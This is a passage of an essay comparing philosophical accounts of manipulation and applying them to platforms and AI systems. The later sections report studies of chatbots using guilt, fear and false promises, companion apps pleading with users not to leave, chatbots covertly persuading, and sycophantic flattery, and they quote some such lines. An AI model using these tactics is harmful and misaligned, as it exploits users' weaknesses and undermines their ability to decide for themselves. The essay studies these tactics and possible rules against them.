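Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object that people can be manipulated into better choices, as when friends secretly plant true articles about calories to keep a drinker sober. This counts more heavily against Barnhill than against Noggle. Noggle's definition is about worse attitudes, which can still lead to better choices. If I exaggerate the dangers of smoking to get you to stop, I have given you a false belief and done you a favour, and Noggle can call that manipulation. Barnhill has to rely on the word "typically" in her definition and say that scaring people with exaggerations usually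 does them no good.

The planted articles are a harder case for Noggle because they don't seem to make any of the drinker's attitudes worse. The articles are true, and the drinker was already worried about weight. Perhaps the friends made the drinker give calories more attention than they deserve, but we don't have to read the story that way. Noggle would probably have to say that the friends were sneaky but not manipulative. That seems no stranger than saying that open guilt trips aren't manipulation.

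### Pressure

Trickery accounts have more trouble explaining nagging and emotional blackmail, which needn't involve any faulty belief or feeling. The pressure account starts from such tactics and places manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of the pressure account in their 1986 book on informed consent. In one of their examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but feels intimidated and agrees for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

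The pressure account fails as a complete definition because it leaves out the most familiar cases. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello into believing that Desdemona is unfaithful without putting any pressure on him. But most of the account's defenders claim only that pressure is enough for manipulation, and allow that there are other kinds.

One could also define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978. He began with deception, pressure and playing on a supposed weakness, then dropped pressure as a separate category because he thought it was manipulative only when aimed at a weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. A combined definition fits more cases than one based on trickery or pressure alone. But it doesn't explain why we use one word for both, and Noggle thinks we should look hard for something they have in common before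 accepting that there is nothing.

### The Mistake Account

Noggle defines manipulation in terms of mistakes. In *Manipulation* (2025), he holds that tactics as different as gaslighting, flattery and nagging all work by inducing them. Trickery gets the target to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other attitude. Pressure gets the target to act akratically, that is, against their own judgement of what would be best.

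Noggle put the claim about pressure more strongly in an earlier article, *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, where he argued that manipulative pressure works *only* if the target acts akratically, against their own better judgment. Suppose a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. The parent thinks that buying it would be wrong, and still thinks so at the till, but pays because the nagging has become unbearable. The parent has made a mistake by their own standards, just as someone who believes a lie has made a mistake.

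The theory accounts naturally for open temptation. Gorin's recovering alcoholic presumably knows that she shouldn't drink and does so in a weak moment, which is a clear case of akrasia. But a drinker who stays at home after reading true articles about calories has made no mistake. So under the Mistake Account, open temptation is manipulation and the secret use of the articles is not, which is the reverse of what follows from the hidden-influence account.

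Its weak point is the claim about akrasia. The parent might decide that a few quiet weeks are worth the price of a phone, and might be right. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient may need that doctor for years, so keeping on good terms could be a sensible reason to take the drug. In that case neither acts against their better judgement, yet the nagging and the intimidation are the same. Noggle could reply that manipulation only requires an *attempt* to induce a mistake. But the teenager is trying to get a phone, and probably doesn't mind whether the parent buys it against their better judgement or after careful thought. Klenk's indifference describes that attitude better than an intention to cause a mistake does.

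Noggle says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people. He also mentions a moral worry that, if manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, the theory may not explain why people feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them. People often make mistakes without feeling violated. Noggle and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen have since set out their views side by side in papers posted among the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026).

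### Reasons, reflection and family resemblance

Massimo Renzo's 2025 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is close to Noggle's. Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. The target may fail to do what she has reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. Renzo denies that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Iago, for example, needs Othello to draw conclusions and act on them, and uses that ability for his own ends.

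The clause about wrong reasons lets Renzo's definition cover some manipulation that leads to the right choice. It doesn't clearly cover the planted articles, because avoiding calories is one of the drinker's reasons. Noggle objects that "reasons" could mean, among other things, what is actually best for someone, what seems best to them, or what morality requires. Until Renzo picks a meaning, it is hard to know what he would say about Janice, who has a prudential reason to enjoy her holiday and perhaps a moral one to spare her parents.

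Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage the target's reflection, a definition that avoids talk of reasons. Klenk shares Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's complaint that the word "sufficiently" brings in a judgement about which influences are acceptable, and adds that many influences that don't aim at deliberation aren't manipulative. He is right, but the example of the applicant in the suit shows that his own definition has this problem too. The vagueness may not bother Sunstein much. In a 2025 book he doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, and argues that a legal right against manipulation needs only an approximate definition of the forms that governments should regulate.

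Cohen thinks the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation is misguided. In *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of his 2025 book, he complains that we still lack a broad philosophical theory of manipulation. His own theory treats it as a cluster concept, held together by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. An influence fits the metaphor better the more it exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects the target doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation, but none of these features is required.

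On this view, secrecy is evidence of manipulation but not essential to it. This explains why the hidden-influence account is so plausible and why cases of open manipulation are still a problem for it. A drawback of Cohen's view is that it blurs the boundaries of manipulation. Like Klenk, he also counts much harmless behaviour as manipulation, including the small tactics people use to put a nervous guest at ease, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

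### Four cases compared

Manipulation comes in degrees on Cohen's theory, so there is no simple verdict from it on the cases below. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and the philosophers who proposed those definitions might dispute some of the verdicts. Most defenders of the pressure account think pressure is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary, so a "no" in its row means only that the case doesn't count as manipulation because of pressure.

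| Account | Open guilt trip (Mike and Janice) | Open temptation (the recovering alcoholic) | Secretly planted true articles | Nagging for a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No: Janice can see what Mike is doing | No: the rival hides nothing | Yes: the drinker doesn't know why the articles appeared | No: the parent knows what the teenager wants |
| Klenk's indifference view | Yes, if Mike repeats himself only because it works | Yes: the rival will use whatever gets her to drink | Only if the friends would equally have used something that gave no reasons | Yes: the repetition is there to wear the parent down |
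| Noggle's 1996 trickery account | No: Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate | Yes, if the rival thinks she shouldn't want the drink | No: the facts are true and the worry is reasonable | No: it needs no faulty attitude |
| Noggle's Mistake Account | Yes, if her guilt is excessive or she cancels against her better judgement | Yes: she drinks against her better judgement | No: the drinker makes no mistake | Yes, if the parent gives in against their better judgement |
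| Pressure account | Yes: guilt is the price of going | No: refusing a drink brings no penalty | No: nobody presses the drinker | Yes: the nagging stops only when the parent agrees |
| Rudinow's disjunctive account | Yes, if Mike is playing on a weakness | Yes: the rival plays on her addiction | Yes, if worrying about weight is a weakness | Only if it plays on a weakness, such as a short temper |
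| Renzo's account | Yes, if Mike means the guilt to distort her judgement | Yes: the rival wants her to fail to act on her reasons | Probably not: the drinker acts on a real reason | Yes, if it is meant to stop the parent judging well |
| Sunstein's account | Probably: guilt crowds out reflection | Probably: craving crowds out reflection | Probably not: the articles give the drinker something to think about | Probably: repetition gives the parent nothing new to consider |

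## What the definitions say about online platforms and AI systems

### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

Susser and colleagues applied their account to three companies that journalists and researchers had accused of manipulating people, including Facebook. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document that described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook called the report misleading and denied targeting adverts in this way. Susser and colleagues leave open whether Facebook did so, but they consider such targeting manipulative "beyond any doubt", because it exploits a particular person's weakness and few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advert at that moment.

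The consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on perhaps 87 million Facebook users, most of them friends of people who had taken a personality quiz. One of its co-founders said it had built models to target people's "inner demons". Susser and colleagues conclude that the company engaged in manipulative practices, because voters were unlikely to know that anyone had tailored the adverts to them. This conclusion does not depend on whether the company changed many votes, which is in doubt.

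Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors and looks for ways to keep them on the road without ordering them to work. It showed them "heat maps" that mixed current demand with predicted demand, a practice Susser and colleagues judge clearly manipulative. It also queued up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended. Drivers who tried to log off might see a message saying "Make more money, don't stop now!" or learn that they were $10 short of making $330.

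Susser and colleagues don't think Uber's queueing is obviously manipulative, since drivers probably understand it and may feel pressured but not tricked. They say more firmly that the log-off messages are not manipulative, because the messages are neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the earnings goals to a driver's upcoming bills.

The difference between the Facebook adverts and the log-off messages is smaller than these verdicts suggest. A teenager can see the advert and knows that somebody wants to sell something, but doesn't know why it appeared just then. A driver can see that Uber wants more driving, but may not know that the $330 goal is arbitrary and that Uber shows it because people like to reach goals. Susser and colleagues could reply that the driver's rough assumptions are correct and the teenager's are not.

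Klenk defines influence as manipulative when the influencer doesn't care about revealing reasons, so both of Uber's open tactics look manipulative on his definition. High demand is a reason to keep driving and an arbitrary goal isn't, but Uber seems to cite both because they keep drivers working. Automatic queueing gives drivers no reasons and works because refusing a ride takes slightly more effort than accepting one.

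Noggle's Mistake Account gives less uniform answers. A driver makes a small mistake if he cares more about the last $10 before $330 than about any other $10, or if he thinks it is time to go home but drives on anyway. A driver who needs another fare makes no mistake. Uber sends them all the same message, so Noggle would have to ask whether Uber was trying to cause the mistakes. Uber's use of a well-known weakness for goals suggests that it was. The queueing of rides is harder to judge, because accepting a ride without much thought often isn't a mistake.

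### Manipulation without a manipulator

Uber knew what it wanted its drivers to do, but a recommender system, the software that picks which posts or videos to show someone, may influence people in ways nobody planned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender trained to keep people engaged. It might learn to draw viewers into a long series of videos, which they finish only because they have already watched so much.

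Fleur Jongepier and Klenk edited *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Their own chapter discusses an apology imagined by the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone is sorry for manipulating another person but "didn't mean to" and didn't realise it was happening. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. If so, technology without intentions can make a person's manipulation more powerful but can't manipulate anyone itself.

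Other contributors to the volume look for alternatives. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is emergent, and closer to collective action than to one person's plan. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest that we might talk *as if* machines could manipulate us, even if they literally can't, and also consider asking what purpose the concept of manipulation should serve.

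The hidden-influence account fits the video recommender badly. Susser and colleagues require somebody to intend the concealment, and nobody did if the engineers never knew about the tactic. The recommender wouldn't count as a manipulative practice either, since that category also depends on intended concealment. It could count as manipulative if the company found out what the system was doing and quietly left it running. People also judge accidents differently from plans, so it isn't absurd for intentions to matter this much, but it gives companies a reason to avoid finding out what their systems do.

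Noggle's account has a similar difficulty. A viewer who finishes a series only because of the hours already spent on it has made a mistake, but if manipulation requires an attempt to induce mistakes, it is unclear who made the attempt.

Klenk's later view avoids the problem by making manipulation depend on the function that explains the influence. If the company keeps the recommender because it increases viewing, and not because it shows people any reason to watch, the influence is manipulative regardless of what anyone intended. The same goes for a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings in training. Klenk remarked in 2021 that machines can't grasp reasons, but that was before chatbots could argue for a position and answer a user's objections. It makes sense to ask whether such a chatbot produced an argument because it gave the user a reason or only because it was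 likely to persuade them.

### How AI researchers define manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions:

- **Incentives:** influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
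- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off, on some standard of comparison.

An AI system may have an incentive to influence people without ever learning to act on it, and it may do something manipulative by chance. To look for an incentive, researchers can draw a causal diagram of the training set-up and check whether the system can increase its reward by changing the user. To look for intent, they can check whether the system adapts its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence. This test doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind, so defenders of the hidden-influence account could use something like it to test whether a machine "intends" to conceal what it is doing.

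Carroll and colleagues follow the hidden-influence account closely on covertness, which they call "likely to be a prerequisite" for manipulation because they too think that an influence people know about must be either persuasion or coercion. Uber's log-off messages seem to be neither, since a driver can resent them and keep driving despite being free to go home. Carroll and colleagues also admit that it is unclear whether people would have to be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is there at all. If not understanding how a system works were enough, nearly every recommender system would be covert.

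*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on defining terms in what was then a draft law, also used covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion. More recent work is less strict. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as something that "often operates covertly".

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It cites Susser, Klenk and Noggle in support, although the three disagree about what manipulation is. The researchers measured manipulation by looking for eight kinds of cue in a chatbot's replies, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and pressure to conform. Guilt and social pressure can work without being hidden, so these cues are closer to Noggle's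 list of tactics than to hidden influence.

Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' minds about public policies, investments or health supplements. When the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies about policy contained at least one. When they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% did. In the policy studies, the model was more persuasive than cards with one-sided information under both sets of instructions, with no significant difference between the two.

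By this measure, more than nine in ten replies under the milder instructions contained no manipulative cue. On the hidden-influence account, all of those conversations could be manipulative if participants didn't realise that the model had a side to argue for. The quality of the arguments wouldn't matter, just as it didn't matter that the articles about calories were true.

### Companions that object to goodbyes

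Companion apps offer people an artificial friend or partner to talk to, and many make more money the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user there, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, made no such attempts.

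They then asked 1,161 people to talk to an AI companion for fifteen minutes and say goodbye. People who received a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds, and those who read that the companion had "one more thing" to say stayed for 98. The other three tactics also kept people talking.

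Guilt explained none of these effects, even for the needy plea. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing, while anger led people to write more without staying longer. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving.

A chatbot's plea to stay is hardly hidden, and most users can probably guess that the company wants them to keep talking. On the hidden-influence account, the plea is an open guilt trip and not manipulation, unless the user believes that the chatbot needs them, in which case it is deception. On Klenk's later view, it is manipulative if the app produces such pleas because they keep people there. That is likely but not certain, because De Freitas and colleagues didn't see how the companies had built their apps, and a language model can also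 pick up manipulative behaviour from novels in its training data. For Noggle, it would matter whether people stayed against their better judgement. Some of those who kept repeating that they had to go may have stayed against theirs, but staying to hear one more thing, or to be polite for half a minute, isn't obviously a mistake.

Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how manipulative it was. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now". This is some evidence that ordinary speakers apply the word to open pressure, as critics of the covertness thesis say. It isn't conclusive, because the raters may have been thinking of the company's motives, and they could rate a tactic as more manipulative than the neutral reply without finding it very manipulative.

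### Labels, warnings and disclosed instructions

If manipulation depends on hiding something, disclosure should reduce it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that a language model had written in favour of a policy. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference to their effect.

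The label may have disclosed the wrong thing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who received no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label alone gave them almost no new information.

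This result fits the hidden-influence account better than the results of the experiments on disclosed nudges did, because people who knew what the chatbot was trying to do could partly resist it. The remaining 6.3 points needn't be due to manipulation, since the chatbot argued with facts and evidence and some participants may have found it convincing.

The people who saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. They had just learned that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal, and Susser and colleagues would expect people to feel manipulated when they discover something like that. So the result is less of a problem than it seems for their account, on which openness removes manipulation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's position, its method and its order to conceal all at once, so we can't tell which of these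 changed people's responses.

Warnings seem to be less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were about as sure that they were in the right and about as willing to make amends.

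The results don't rule out a small benefit, and the banner was vaguer than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card. The banner described what the chatbot *might* do, whereas the card quoted the chatbot's instructions. Even so, these people resemble Klenk's Marianne, who knows that Twitter is stirring up her resentment but still feels it.

### Disclosure or limits on design

A regulator who accepts the hidden-influence account would naturally start with disclosure, which should cover what a system is trying to do as well as the fact that it is a machine. But Susser and colleagues don't want to leave users to protect themselves. They argue that people can't resist influences they don't know about, and that governments should begin by holding accountable the few companies that control the tools. Klenk's worry that the covertness thesis leads to public education therefore doesn't fit their recommendations.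 A more serious problem is that the account doesn't count fully disclosed influence as manipulation. If a companion app warned new users that its characters would beg them to stay, a regulator could not object to the begging as manipulation.

On Klenk's view, the warning wouldn't help, because the app would still be using the pleas to keep people talking. Regulators would have to look at why companies choose their designs, and they might forbid companion apps from arguing when users say goodbye. Flourish already works without such replies. But Klenk's definition is so broad that regulators would need a further test to decide what else to forbid.

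Noggle's theory suggests paying attention to what users think they should be doing. Carroll and colleagues propose that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and factor the answer into its recommendations. They point out that companies have a conflict of interest, since some people would ask for less time. To reduce flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest chatbots that offer several perspectives, or that ask questions to help people think a situation through before reassuring them.

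European Union law both requires disclosure and limits design. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that this kind of disclosure made no difference in their experiment. They would rather build on the EU's rules for political advertising, under which advertisers must name their sponsors and, if they use personal data, explain how they selected their audience.

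Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The influence doesn't have to be hidden. Recital 29, which explains the ban, includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so open pressure could qualify. The ban also applies when the distortion is only an effect of the system and not its objective, although the word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about tactics that a system learned by itself.

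The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only to practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Keeping someone in a chat for an extra half-minute almost certainly doesn't meet that standard, but keeping a lonely teenager up night after night might.
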